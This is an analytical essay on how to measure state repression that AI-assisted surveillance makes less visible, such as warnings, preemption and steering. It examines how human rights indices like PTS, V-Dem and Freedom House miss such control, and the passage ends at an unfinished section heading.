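# Measuring AI-enabled repression that leaves no visible coercion

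## What repression without visible coercion is and what can be measured

Governments can suppress dissent while arresting and injuring very few people. Police can stop a protest before anyone gathers. Officials can send small warnings and fines until people change their habits, and they can shape what people see so that fewer of them think of protesting. Political scientists treat all of this as repression. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes it easier, because software can watch and sort a whole population where officers could once follow only a few suspects. Such repression is hard to measure, since most measures count arrests, injuries and deaths.

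Two episodes in Zimbabwe, neither of which needed AI, show the difficulty. On 19 February 2011, police in Harare raided a meeting where activists were watching a video about the uprisings in Egypt and Tunisia. They arrested all 46 people there, and the authorities charged 45 of them with treason or with trying to overthrow the government, according to Human Rights Watch's *Zimbabwe Free Activists Charged Viewing Mideast Video* (2011). Treason carried life in prison or the death penalty. A Facebook group had called a "million citizen march" for 1 March. The weekend before, armoured cars, water cannon and trucks of riot police drove through Harare and its townships, and on the day nobody marched, according to WL Central's *No million citizen march in #Zimbabwe, UN expresses concern over imprisonment #Mar1* (2011).

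On 1 August 2018, people protested in Harare over delayed election results, and soldiers and riot police fired live ammunition at them. Human Rights Watch's *Still No Accountability for Zimbabwe's 2018 Abuses* (2026) reports six dead and 35 injured. One of the dead was a 53-year-old woman whom soldiers shot in the back as she was going home from work.

*Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2022) compares how the United States reacted to the two episodes. The U.S. government expressed concern in 2011 and imposed sanctions after 2018. In a March 2020 press release, *Treasury Sanctions Two Individuals for Human Rights Abuse in Zimbabwe*, the U.S. Department of the Treasury blamed Anselem Sanyatwe, who had commanded the army's Presidential Guard Brigade, for sending out the troops.

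The shootings had left bodies, footage, and a commander whom foreign officials could name. Witnesses matter a great deal. *When Repression Backfires* (Martin, 2026) recounts that Indonesian troops had carried out several massacres in occupied East Timor with little outcry abroad, but Western journalists saw the one in Dili in November 1991 and got their footage out, and the outrage helped lead to East Timor's independence. After the march that never happened, a foreign government could point to a criminal case about a video and to some unexplained armoured cars, but not to a protest. It could not even be sure that there would have been one, since the Facebook group had only 1,292 members and WL Central allowed that the streets might have been empty for some reason other than the riot police.

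A second pair of cases comes from Cuba. In July 2021, security forces violently put down protests, and the United States imposed sanctions. In November, agents confined dissidents to their homes to prevent a protest, and Andirin and colleagues note that no sanctions followed. If outsiders punish only the violence, a government has a reason to stop protests before they start.

Visible violence does not reliably bring justice either. The US Treasury's sanctions office took Sanyatwe off its list in March 2024, when the United States ended its Zimbabwe sanctions programme (OFAC, 2024). Eight years after the shootings, Human Rights Watch could find no one Zimbabwe had arrested or prosecuted for them.

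### Terms and a typology

Repression is state action, or the threat of it, that makes dissent or political organising harder or riskier. Preventive repression, or prevention, stops dissent before it happens, while suppression acts against dissent already under way. Both have occurred in Harare, prevention in 2011 and suppression in 2018.

Earl, Maher and Pan (2022), in *The digital repression of social movements, protest, and activism*, use a broader definition. They include anything that raises the costs of activism or is meant to, whoever does it. Their review sorts digital repression by who acts, by whether the action is overt or covert, and by whether it works through coercion or channelling. Coercion punishes or threatens to punish. Channelling makes some kinds of activity easier or more rewarding than others, so that people drift towards what the authorities can live with. Leaving the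 actor aside, that gives four cells:

| | Coercion | Channelling |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | Soldiers fire on a crowd | Published rules reserve grants for associations that stay out of politics |
| Covert | Unidentified men abduct an activist | Officials flood social media with entertainment under false names |

An army, a local police force or a company can fill any of these cells. According to Scientific American's *Russia Is Using 'Digital Repression' to Suppress Dissent*, the review covered 192 studies, and the would-be repressors in them included corporations and powerful individuals.

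Repression can be overt to its target but invisible to everyone else, as when a police officer phones a student to advise her against attending a rally. The public's view matters more for measurement, so repression counts as revealed if the public can observe it and concealed if the state hides it from the public.

The outer boundary of repression is harder to draw, especially in democracies. *The Infrapolitics of Repression* (Chevallier, Dussault and colleagues, 2026) introduces studies, mostly from Quebec, France and other democracies, of verbal warnings, withheld information, unofficial exclusions and threats to funding. Some participants in France's Yellow Vest protests accumulated fines of thousands or even tens of thousands of euros, often on weak legal grounds. Officials seldom carry out threats to cut a group's grant, and seldom need to. But repression is often not the official purpose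 of these mechanisms, and a grants office also makes ordinary funding decisions. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to require proof of intent. Judging by effect identifies more of the quiet cases, but it will sometimes misclassify a badly run office as repressive.

### Preemption, correction and steering

Preemption is the mechanism behind most preventive repression. *Seeing Protest Before It Happens (2026)*, a conference abstract, divides it into perception, prediction and preemption proper. The state gathers signals of possible dissent, such as posts, purchases or movements, uses them to estimate risk, and intervenes early enough that no protest enters the record. The Harare raid followed this sequence without any computer. Police learned of a meeting, took it for the start of something larger, and arrested the people in the room. The abstract reports a correlation between predictive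 monitoring and lower mobilisation, but the analysis is preliminary, and the correlation could also arise if governments install such systems where mobilisation was already low.

Low-intensity correction targets individuals and works by repetition. Someone departs slightly from what the authorities want, perhaps by sharing a post or standing near a demonstration. An official or a program detects the act and links it to a name. The person then gets a text message or a call from the police, or has an account suspended. Most people adjust, and some tell their friends. Those who carry on get a larger penalty next time. As people learn the rules, fewer need correcting, so the system will issue fewer penalties as it succeeds.

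The result is deterrence, in which people refrain from dissent because they expect a penalty, and the state need not act. Many will self-censor, withholding or altering what they would say for fear of the consequences. Some will go further and publicly state a political preference they do not hold, which political scientists call preference falsification. In both cases the person still has a private opinion, which a careful enough researcher might find.

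Steering shapes what people see or are offered so that they choose differently, without forbidding anything. It may leave no private opinion to find. Jennifer Earl, the sociologist who co-wrote the 2022 review, described one version to Scientific American as "information channeling". Governments that cannot delete everything they dislike fill social media with other material, which in China has included entertainment and cheerful stories about local government. Readers follow what is plentiful and easy to find. The unwelcome story may still be online, but fewer people come across it, and those who miss it have no penalty to report and no reason to feel that anything was done to them.

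### What AI changes

All three mechanisms are older than AI, but each begins with watching and sorting people, which used to take a great deal of labour. A clerk who reads 500 messages a day needs 2,000 working days to read a million, while software can classify them in hours. CNAS (2020), an American security think tank, warned that AI was making it easy for governments to identify, monitor and target their opponents. Earl told Scientific American, more modestly, that repressors have always used surveillance and that digital tools change its scale and efficiency.

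Reducing the labour of sorting matters most for correction. No police force would assign a detective to find out who had shared a mildly rude cartoon, because the resulting warning would not justify the effort. When the search takes almost no work, small offences become worth pursuing, and a government can replace a few harsh punishments with many mild ones.

AI's role is difficult to establish because a phone call from the police sounds the same whether an informer or a classifier supplied the name. Evidence that control has grown is not enough to conclude that AI caused the growth, so a study of AI's contribution needs a comparison with places or periods that lacked the software.

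### Why a count of incidents fails

Most datasets on repression start from incidents that journalists, monitors or experts have noticed, so they can miss what the state conceals. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) cites Brazil's military regime, which told its torturers to "press hard without leaving marks". Concealment can also distort the trend. Suppose that a regime commits 100 repressive acts in one year and hides 20, then commits 140 the next year and hides 90. The visible count falls from 80 to 50 while repression rises by 40 per cent, so a donor who rewarded the lower count would be rewarding a more repressive regime. In the paper's model, visible repression can fall while total repression rises when concealment becomes easier, because hidden repression replaces the open kind and repression as a whole becomes more attractive.

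Event counts also miss preventive repression, but for a different reason. The state may close a square or cancel a train, and no clash follows for a reporter to describe. When Andirin and colleagues wrote, several datasets tracked open conflict between states and citizens, but nobody was systematically measuring preventive repression across the world. They infer prevention from how hard protests are to predict.

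Deterrence may involve no repressive act at all. Titova and colleagues therefore treat it as a separate problem from concealment. Even an observer who saw every repressive act would miss the people who stayed at home because they expected one.

The three failures differ in what evidence could come to light. Concealed acts leave victims and often paperwork. For example, researchers learned the extent of forced disappearances in Guatemala years afterwards, from a UN-mandated commission and classified police files. Prevention leaves orders and closures, which can be found if somebody thinks to look for them. When people decide not to go, there is no archive that lists who they were.

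### An older problem about power

Political scientists met this difficulty sixty years ago in studies of American local government. They usually measured power by seeing who prevailed when a community made decisions. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) objected that power also works by keeping issues from reaching a decision. It called this "nondecision-making", which means limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. For example, if a town council never debates a factory's smoke, there is no decision from which to identify a losing side.

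They also pointed out that obedience is weak evidence of power. In their example, an armed sentry shouts "Halt or I'll shoot!" at a man in uniform, who halts. If the man is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, he would have halted for an unarmed one too, so the sentry has exercised no power over him, even though an observer would think the gun made him stop. A related problem is what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated reactions. A president who sends Congress only the bills it already likes will see them all pass, and a government that asks for nothing unpopular will appear to have an obedient public.

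Bachrach and Baratz argue that a threat works only if its target knows what the other side wants, regards the penalty as a loss, cares more about that loss than about what they would give up by complying, and believes the penalty would really follow. These conditions are useful for studying low-intensity correction because researchers can ask people about each one. They do not fit steering, because someone who never learns that they had a choice is not weighing a threat. Bachrach and Baratz classed manipulation under force for that reason.

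In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes described a third dimension of power, beyond winning open conflicts and controlling the agenda, which is the shaping of what people want. In a passage quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social Theory and the Problem of Power Pt 4* (2013), he describes the "supreme exercise of power" as "to get others to have the desires you want them to have". In a recent preface to the book, published by the magazine Circus Bazaar, Lukes connects the dimensions, writing that censorship can lead people to censor themselves and that self-censorship can in time turn into belief. He also concedes that the third dimension is especially hard for a social scientist to find evidence for.

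Critics argued that the problem goes deeper than missing evidence, because if power can produce contentment, an observer can call any quiet society oppressed and no amount of contentment will count against the claim. The observer also has to decide what people would want if nobody had shaped their wants. Social Theory Applied's *Social Theory and the Problem of Power Part 5* (2013) objects that this replaces one unequal relationship with another, and quotes David West's complaint that Lukes's theory ends up justifying paternalism.

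Lukes argued that anyone who alleges power must show what people would have said or done without the control. Where there is no open conflict, the evidence for this counterfactual must be indirect. His example was Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in American cities, which compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a clean-air law in 1949, while Gary, where a single company dominated, did not pass one until 1962. Lukes thought it obvious that informed citizens would rather not be poisoned, as long as cleaner air did not cost them their jobs. The counterfactual therefore depends on what else would have changed, even in a case as favourable as this one.

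The philosopher Brian Barry made the same distinction. According to *Power and Luck* (2012), he defined power as the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, and called it luck when the outcome would have suited the actor anyway. In that sense, a government is lucky if its citizens are already content.

This answer meets the objection better for some mechanisms than for others. A researcher studying a warning only has to ask what the person would have posted without it, without judging that person's real interests. The charge of paternalism still largely applies to steering, because steering may have changed what people want, and their own testimony no longer settles what they would have wanted without it. Researchers need tests designed specifically to distinguish control from contentment.

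### Four things a study can measure

Much confusion comes from using one of four quantities as a stand-in for another. Capacity is how many people the state can watch, identify or reach. Acts are what the state does, even if it only sends a single text message. Willingness to prevent, or preventiveness, is how readily a government blocks a protest that it thinks may occur. It equals one minus the lowest probability of protest at which the government acts, so police who step in once they see a 40 per cent chance of a protest score 0.6. Lost speech or action is what people would have said or done without the control, minus what they actually said or did. It can be negative, because repression often brings out more protesters, as Earl told Scientific American.

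An invented town of 100,000 people shows how much the four can differ. Assume its residents would have held 20 protests each year if left alone. At the start of year 2, the police buy a system that can monitor everyone's phone and send warnings. By year 3, residents have learned what triggers a warning. In year 4, a new mayor quietly tells the police to leave almost all protests alone but keeps the system running.

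| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity: residents the police can monitor | 500 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Acts: arrests | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Acts: warnings by text message | 0 | 2,000 | 150 | 0 |
| Preventiveness | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Protests held | 14 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Protests lost, out of 20 | 6 | 16 | 19 | 12 |

A monitor who counts only arrests sees steady improvement from year 1 to year 3, while the number of lost protests more than triples. Including warnings in the count helps in year 2 but misleads in year 3, when warnings fall by more than 90% and lost protests peak. An inventory of equipment is the same in years 3 and 4. Preventiveness does change under the new mayor, but twelve protests are still lost that year because residents have not yet found out that the police have changed.

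The last row depends on the figure of 20, which a real researcher would have to estimate. If a pay settlement at the town's main employer had ended most of the residents' grievances in year 3, they might have wanted to hold only one protest. The loss would then be zero, even if every other number in that column stayed the same.

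## What existing human rights and freedom indices record and miss

Few researchers can count warnings and abandoned protests themselves, so most of them, like some governments, use a ready-made score from one of a handful of indices. Titova and colleagues note that the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, uses ratings from the American nonprofit Freedom House to help decide which countries are eligible for aid. Some indices exclude control without visible coercion by design. Others include a question that covers it, but the answer depends on whether anyone has told the experts who answer it about such control.

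An invented country of ten million people illustrates the differences. In one year, its security forces kill nobody and hold no political prisoners. Police software sends 40,000 text messages warning people about posts they have shared. The railway's booking system blocks 2,000 journeys by people on a police list, mostly in weeks when the opposition has called a rally in the capital. By December, people are publishing 60 per cent fewer political posts than a year earlier.

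### Indices that code written reports

The Political Terror Scale (PTS), run from the University of North Carolina at Asheville, has scores going back to 1976. Its coders read the annual country reports of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the US State Department, and score each one from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Coders must ignore anything they know about the country from other sources. At least two people score every report, and they agree in about 80 per cent of cases (Haschke 2025, *The Political Terror Scale (PTS) Codebook*).

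They look for violence and confinement by agents of the state, including killings, torture, disappearances, arbitrary arrest and political imprisonment. They weigh how severe and frequent the abuses are and how much of the population is exposed. They do not code censorship, unlawful searches or restrictions on the press and on associations. Haschke cites a State Department passage on Brazil in 2019 that describes police stopping people and searching homes in poor neighbourhoods without warrants, none of which affects Brazil's score.

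The invented country would get a 1, the level for places where people "are not imprisoned for their view", because the scale does not cover warning messages or refused tickets. If police had held some of the travellers at the station for a few hours, a coder might call it arbitrary detention and be unsure whether to give a 1 or a 2. Under the codebook, coders who are unsure give the country the benefit of the doubt and choose the lower number. If the same police had beaten protesters the year before and then switched to text messages, the country's score would probably have improved.

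The Political Terror Scale (PTS) does what its makers intended, but it can mislead people who use it as a general repression score. Haschke points out that it does not exclusively measure repression, because coders count the killing of a suspected criminal in the same way as the assassination of a political challenger. The scale also misses some repression. The codebook includes a passage from the State Department's 2019 report on Uzbekistan, where activists said that physical abuse of political and religious detainees had decreased somewhat and that officials relied more on humiliation and on threats to activists' families. PTS coders can count psychological torture inside a prison, but they have no category for a threatening call to an activist's relative.

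CIRIGHTS uses much the same documents. It grew out of an older dataset, CIRI, and Wood and Gibney (2010) noted in *The Political Terror Scale (PTS)* that CIRI's coders and their own used the same source material. CIRIGHTS scores each right separately, usually from 0 to 2. For torture, a country gets 2 if the reports describe no cases, 1 for up to 49 and 0 for 50 or more. It has one score for speech, another for assembly and association, and another for movement within the country.

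The invented country would therefore get full marks for killings, disappearances, torture and political imprisonment, and probably a 1 for domestic movement. It might also get a 1 for speech, though a coder looking for censorship could reasonably decide that a warning sent after publication doesn't count. A three-step scale can also miss large differences in the amount of repression. The movement score would probably be the same if the railway had blocked 200 journeys, and the country could send ten times as many warnings the next year without changing its speech score.

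The CIRIGHTS team may be able to do better. According to the Global Rights Project's *2025 GRIP Report* (2025), one of its researchers worked on a dataset of digital repression in 195 countries, which could give the warnings their own category. But her source was again the State Department's reports, so a warning would count only if an American diplomat had heard about it and an editor in Washington had kept it in the report.

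### Indices that ask experts

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, surveys more than 4,000 experts on individual countries. Each expert picks a level on a short scale, often 0 to 4. Some experts are stricter than others, so V-Dem also has experts rate invented cases, and a statistical model uses the differences in those ratings to put everyone's answers on a common scale. The model produces an estimate with a range of uncertainty.

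Since 2019, V-Dem has included questions about digital society, including how comprehensively the government monitors political content on social media and how likely police are to arrest someone for posting against the government. The invented country would score near the bottom on monitoring but get the best score on arrests, because the police arrest nobody. A researcher who used the arrest question to measure online repression would therefore rate the country as exemplary in the year that most of the political posts disappeared.

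An older V-Dem question, about whether people can openly discuss politics at home and in public, suits the case better. The country would probably score in the middle of that scale, since harassment is common there but mild. V-Dem's question on self-censorship concerns journalists, so it would not directly measure the 60 per cent fall in posts by everybody else.

*Freedom in the World*, Freedom House's main annual survey, covers 195 countries and 13 territories. Analysts give 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions, for a maximum of 100, and defend their scores at meetings with outside advisers. Three of the questions in the 2026 method, as Freedom House (2026) sets it out, fit the invented year:

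- Question D4 is about whether people can express personal views "without fear of surveillance or retribution".
- Question E1 is about freedom of assembly, and its guidance mentions police who detain protesters to keep them from protesting.
- Question G1 is about freedom of movement, including whether people need permission to travel inside the country.

Suppose the country had 80 points the year before, with a 3 on each of these indicators. A well-informed analyst might take two points off D4 and one off each of the others, which leaves 76, and the country would probably still count as Free.

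Freedom House's scoring rule captures sudden changes, such as coups, better than control that builds gradually. Freedom House uses the previous year's score as its benchmark and typically changes it only after "a real-world development", such as a crackdown on the media. It registers gradual changes only occasionally. A government that sent 10,000 warnings in the first year, 20,000 in the second, 30,000 in the third and 40,000 in the fourth would give analysts no obvious point at which to lower its score. The rule exists for a good reason, to keep scores from fluctuating whenever a new analyst takes over.

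*Freedom on the Net*, the organisation's survey of the internet, comes closest to covering the invented year. Its 21 questions carry different numbers of points, which again total 100, and Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* lists several that apply. Self-censorship is worth up to 4 points, and the guidance covers ordinary users and private messages as well as journalists. Surveillance is worth 6, and the guidance mentions AI. Intimidation outside the law is worth 5 and includes verbal threats and travel restrictions if they are a response to what people did online. The freedom to organise online is worth 6. Manipulation of online information by governments or other powerful actors is worth 4, and this is one of the few questions in any of these indices that could record steering.

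If the country started at 75, it might lose two points each for self-censorship and surveillance and one each for intimidation and organising. Its score would fall to 69, moving it from Free to Partly Free. The loss for intimidation is small because that question also covers murder and torture, and researchers need to reserve some of its five points for governments that commit them.

The Human Rights Measurement Initiative (HRMI) surveys professional human rights monitors, most of whom live in the country concerned. Of all these experts, they are the most likely to have seen one of the messages. HRMI's *Right to opinion and expression* (2025) scores each country from 0 to 10, with an uncertainty band. The invented country might get a 5 or a 6, perhaps with a wide band, because some respondents would know dozens of people who had received a warning and others would know none. Its scores for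 freedom from torture and execution would be near 10. But HRMI published expression scores for only 38 countries for 2024, and Titova and colleagues note that it has no ratings for Russia or Iran. For closed countries, HRMI has to rely more on respondents who live abroad, and it gives no score where it cannot find enough of them.

### Event data

The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) records individual incidents, with the date, place and actors involved. Its researchers use news reports, social media and local partners, and publish new data every week, while the indices above come out once a year. This makes ACLED far better than those indices for seeing what a police force did on the day of a march. The Social Conflict Analysis Database and the automated GDELT project also record incidents from the news.

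A private text message is not an incident of this kind. If a newspaper wrote about the blocked journeys, ACLED might log an entry under "strategic developments", its category for important non-violent events. Otherwise the data would show a country with few protests and no violence against protesters. Where the warnings worked, datasets that draw on social media would also have less evidence, because people who had stopped posting about politics would also have stopped posting about the police officers at the railway station.

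| Source | Material | Scale | Published | Invented year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTS | Annual human rights reports | 1 (best) to 5 | Yearly | 1 |
| CIRIGHTS | Annual human rights reports | 0 to 2 (best) for most rights | Yearly | 2 for physical abuses, about 1 for movement |
| V-Dem | Expert survey | Often 0 to 4 (best) | Yearly | Near 0 for monitoring, top score for arrests |
| *Freedom in the World* | Analysts' research and review meetings | 0 to 100 (best) | Yearly | 80 falls to 76 |
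| *Freedom on the Net* | Staff research, some outside experts | 0 to 100 (best) | Yearly | 75 falls to 69 |
| HRMI | Survey of human rights practitioners | 0 to 10 (best) | Yearly | 5 or 6 for expression, near 10 for torture |
| ACLED | News, social media, local partners | Count of incidents | Weekly | Few protests, no violence |

Apart from the PTS score of 1, these scores are judgements, and another careful reader of the rules might move some of them by a point or two. All the drops also assume that the experts had heard about what was happening. The warnings would be hard to hide because 40,000 people received them, and some will have kept screenshots. The blocked journeys could more easily go unnoticed, since a passenger whose booking fails will often blame the website.

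The seven sources share some of their evidence, so they are not seven independent measurements. PTS and CIRIGHTS coders read many of the same pages. V-Dem's data are also used in other products, including the Global State of Democracy Indices. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Codebook* (2026) credits a V-Dem project manager with developing the method for those indices. When several indices show a country improving, they may all reflect one organisation's failure to find repression. Titova and colleagues found that Freedom House and V-Dem scores for Russia moved with revealed repression and not with the study's own estimate of total repression.

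### Whether the standard has changed

Scores can also mislead over time if monitoring improves. Suppose police torture 100 people in one year and monitors document 30 of them. Ten years later police torture 60 people, but monitors document 42 because there are more local organisations and more phones. Torture has fallen by 40 per cent, while the documented number has risen by 40 per cent. A coder who applies the same rule to both years' reports will conclude that torture increased.

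The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that something like this had happened across the world. He treated respect for human rights as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that nobody can observe directly and that researchers estimate from several imperfect indicators. In simplified form, his model works like this for each indicator, country and year:

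indicator = baseline + weight × true level of respect + error

Earlier models kept the baseline fixed. Fariss let it change from year to year for indicators that coders derive from human rights reports, such as the PTS and CIRI scores. He kept it fixed for indicators built from records of specific events, mainly mass killings and executions, because researchers correct those records as new evidence comes out. If the report-based scores get worse relative to the killings data, Fariss attributes the gap to a stricter standard. His estimates show that average respect for human rights improved considerably over the decades, while estimates with fixed baselines show hardly any improvement.

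David Cingranelli, one of CIRI's founders, and Mikhail Filippov disputed the improvement in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018). They replaced the data on all the lesser abuses, including torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, reran the model, and got the same upward trend. The improvement therefore came from the data on mass killings. Genocides had become rarer, and the model weighted those data heavily enough to set the trend for everything else. When they gave all the indicators similar influence, the improvement disappeared.

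Fariss replied in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* (2019) that his critics had looked for the changing standard mainly in how academics code the reports, whereas his argument was about how monitoring organisations produce them. A coder can follow the same rule for forty years while the reports become longer and more demanding. He also used simulations to support treating mass killing and lesser abuses as parts of one underlying process.

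Forty years of growth in human rights monitoring has probably changed the reports, and the random-number test does not show otherwise. The test does show that the trend in Fariss's scores is very weak evidence about torture or political imprisonment, let alone anything milder. This matters for research on quiet control. Neither version of the model includes an indicator for warnings, so a government that stops killing and starts sending warnings would look better in both.

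Titova and colleagues distinguish this problem from concealment, but the two can occur together. When monitors improve faster at finding abuses than governments do at hiding them, visible repression can rise while total repression falls.

### Whether the experts have changed

Andrew Little and Anne Meng make a similar argument about experts in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They compared expert-based democracy scores with indicators that need little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections and how many journalists governments jail. The expert scores showed democracy declining around the world over the previous decade, but the other indicators showed little sign of it. Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because they had been reading so much about democratic decline.

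V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen answered that the supposedly objective indicators leave out much of what makes a country democratic, and that choosing them involves judgement too. Michael Miller argued that such indicators work especially badly within democracies, where leaders can weaken courts or the press for years and still hold elections they might lose.

Quiet repression makes the disagreement harder to settle. A count of jailed journalists is hard to bias, but a careful government keeps that number low. We would therefore expect a gap between experts and hard indicators if control had become subtler, but also if control had stayed the same and the experts had become more pessimistic. Researchers cannot tell which happened from Little and Meng's comparison and would need another kind of evidence, such as the messages themselves.

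There are also simpler reasons to be cautious about experts. Titova and colleagues point out that institutions usually keep experts' names confidential to protect them, so outsiders can't easily check what the experts know or how they were chosen. Even a conscientious expert may play down a small improvement to keep foreign attention on a country that needs it. V-Dem's model can correct for an expert who is always strict, but correction would be difficult if most experts on a country became stricter in the same year after reading the same alarming article.

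### The 2026 releases

Freedom House published *Freedom in the World* in March 2026. *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (Freedom House, 2026) reports a twentieth consecutive year of decline, with scores falling in 54 countries and rising in 35. Media freedom, personal expression and due process declined the most over the twenty years, so the index responds to more than violence. The team included 134 analysts, about as many as the year before, but the number of advisers fell from around 45 to 28. V-Dem released its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) also in March.

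*Freedom on the Net* has shrunk much more. The 2025 edition covered 72 countries with 89 per cent of the world's internet users, according to Freedom House. The 2026 edition covers 38, because Freedom House paused work on the other 34 (Vesteinsson, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, 2026). Vesteinsson told the launch event that the remaining countries have about 71 per cent of users (transcribed in Hendrix, *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*, 2026). The loss is moderate as a share of users but severe for anyone comparing countries, because nearly half of the country series now stop in May 2025.

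The US government paid for much of the project for years but cut that funding in 2025, as *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) describes. *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) reported that Freedom House laid off a large portion of its staff. Before the cuts, at least one outside researcher or organisation wrote a full report on each country and then argued over the scores at a regional meeting. Because of the cuts, staff now write short summaries and consult independent experts on only some of the countries. A staff member in Washington can follow an internet shutdown about as well as anyone, but it usually takes somebody who lives in a provincial city to find out that the police there have been texting students.

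The largest changes in the 2026 edition mostly follow visible events. Iran fell furthest, after the authorities killed thousands of protesters and then cut most of the population off the internet for about 88 days. Nigeria fell because of long local internet disruptions in Zamfara State. Bangladesh improved the most, in its first year without a shutdown since 2016, though more than 280 journalists there faced politicised charges.

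The Gambia also improved. Part of the evidence is that bloggers and online journalists, who had occasionally reported arrests or violence in recent years, reported none this time. Officials had also loosened censorship and passed a data protection law, so the lack of reports probably reflects a real improvement. In the invented country, the same lack of reports would mean that the warnings were working.

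The United States scored 73 points, the same as the year before. Vesteinsson describes extensive federal surveillance of online activists in Minnesota who were mobilising in response to immigration agents, and prosecutions of online journalists who had covered the protests there. He treats these as part of a pressure that had already lowered the country's score by three points in the previous edition. The total can therefore stay the same despite a good deal of new activity, so it helps to read the text and the scores for individual questions before concluding that nothing happened.

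### Thinner source reports

The PTS and CIRIGHTS have a more basic problem, because they depend on the State Department's annual human rights reports, which have changed. The department published its reports covering 2024 on 12 August 2025, whereas in the previous eight years it had published them in March or April. The reports were also about a third as long as those for 2023, according to Inside Climate News' *US Guts Criticism of Indigenous Rights Abuses*.

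WBHM's *State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights* describes an internal memo, obtained by NPR, that told editors to remove whole categories of violation not "explicitly required by statute" and roughly two-thirds of the content. Axios' *State Department releases scaled-back human rights reports* (2025) records the department's public explanation that it had "streamlined" the reports to make them more useful and to match the legislation behind them. Human Rights Watch's *US Rights Report Mixes Facts, Deception, Political Spin* (2025) also accuses the department of manipulating the record on certain countries.

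How much the cuts to the State Department's reports affect the measurement of quiet repression depends on which parts were removed. Lawfare lists freedom of expression among the categories that the administration reportedly removed. Opinio Juris' *The Trump Administration's Subversion of the State Department's Human Rights Reporting* (2025), a comparison made with help from ChatGPT, found that passages on the harassment of human rights organisations had shrunk or vanished. Warnings and blocked journeys would have appeared in sections like these. Killing and torture, which the PTS measures, are closer to what the law requires the department to cover, so the PTS may lose less information than CIRIGHTS does on speech and movement, or than the new dataset on digital repression does.

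The State Department's reports can also omit physical abuses. Lawfare notes that the report on El Salvador for 2023 described significant human rights abuses and life-threatening prison conditions, while the one for 2024 found "no credible reports of significant human rights abuses". A PTS coder who has read news stories about Salvadoran prisons must disregard them and score only the report's contents. In November 2026, Cedar News' *State Department reports downplay the dangers in countries* (2026) quoted Elliot Young of Lewis & Clark College, who had analysed the reports for the college's Migration and Asylum Lab, as calling them "reverse-engineered".

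Fariss's changing standard refers to monitors slowly becoming more demanding over decades. In this case, one monitor became less demanding between one edition and the next, for reasons unrelated to how governments treated their citizens. A researcher who did not know about the memo could easily mistake the result for progress.

The September 2025 release of the Political Terror Scale (PTS) already includes the shortened State Department reports. It puts 65 of the 198 State Department reports, or 33 per cent, at level 1, compared with 21 per cent of Amnesty's and 7 per cent of Human Rights Watch's. That gap alone doesn't show that the editing changed the scores, because the State Department covers nearly every country and Human Rights Watch concentrates on those with serious problems. A fairer test would check whether State Department and Amnesty scores for the same countries diverged between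 2023 and 2024. If the State Department score improved and the Amnesty score did not, the editing would be the first thing to suspect. The PTS makes this test possible by publishing a separate score for each organisation's reports, but Amnesty covered only 153 countries and territories for 2024, so at least 45 of the places in the State Department's set have no Amnesty report to compare.

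## Whether digital control replaces arrests and violence

An index that misses warnings and blocked journeys can still be useful if governments that send more warnings also arrest more people, because researchers who see arrests rise will know to look for warnings and blocked journeys too. But if warnings replace arrests, the index will stay level or improve while control tightens. Monitors need to form a view early on which is happening, because it determines how far to trust the ordinary measures and how much to spend on new ones.

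### Dictators who kill less

*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) makes the case for replacement, arguing that many recent dictators stay in power by convincing the public that they govern well. Open brutality would spoil that impression, so these rulers manage the media, hold elections they expect to win, and deal with opponents in ways that look non-political. Fidel Castro jailed some dissidents for more than ten years, while his brother Raúl usually held them for a few days. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore recalled that after the Tiananmen Square massacre, he told China's premier how he had once ended a student sit-in. He cut off the water and electricity, told the parents that dysentery was going to spread, and waited.

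To see whether such cases are typical, Guriev and Treisman collected data on leaders who came to power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. They used more than 950 sources, including human rights reports, newspapers and truth commissions, to estimate each leader's political killings per year and the number of political prisoners in the peak year. The share of dictators who averaged more than ten political killings a year fell from 62 per cent of those who took office in the 1980s to 28 per cent of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their peak year fell from 59 per cent for the 1970s group to 16 per cent for the 2000s group.

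The decline in civil wars does not explain the drop. When Guriev and Treisman left out dictators who had faced a war or major insurgency or ruled for more than ten years, the share of the rest with more than ten killings a year fell even further, from 61 per cent for the 1970s group to 17 per cent for the 2000s group.

The most recent group has only 32 dictators, so 28 per cent of it is nine people. Guriev and Treisman also argue that modern autocrats hide their violence, which is a bigger worry than the small sample because it would make the recent numbers too low. On the other hand, they reason that human rights monitoring has improved, which should inflate the recent numbers, so the true decline may be larger than the one they found, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

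Guriev and Treisman's data also provide little evidence about AI, because the last group of leaders they cover took office before 2010. They attribute the shift away from mass violence mainly to economic modernisation, above all the spread of higher education. They show that dictators can often do without mass violence, and they think surveillance technology helps, but they do not test whether it does. They add that such regimes can return to open repression, as may have happened in Turkey, where the government detained tens of thousands of people after the attempted coup of 2016.

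### Studies in which both rise together

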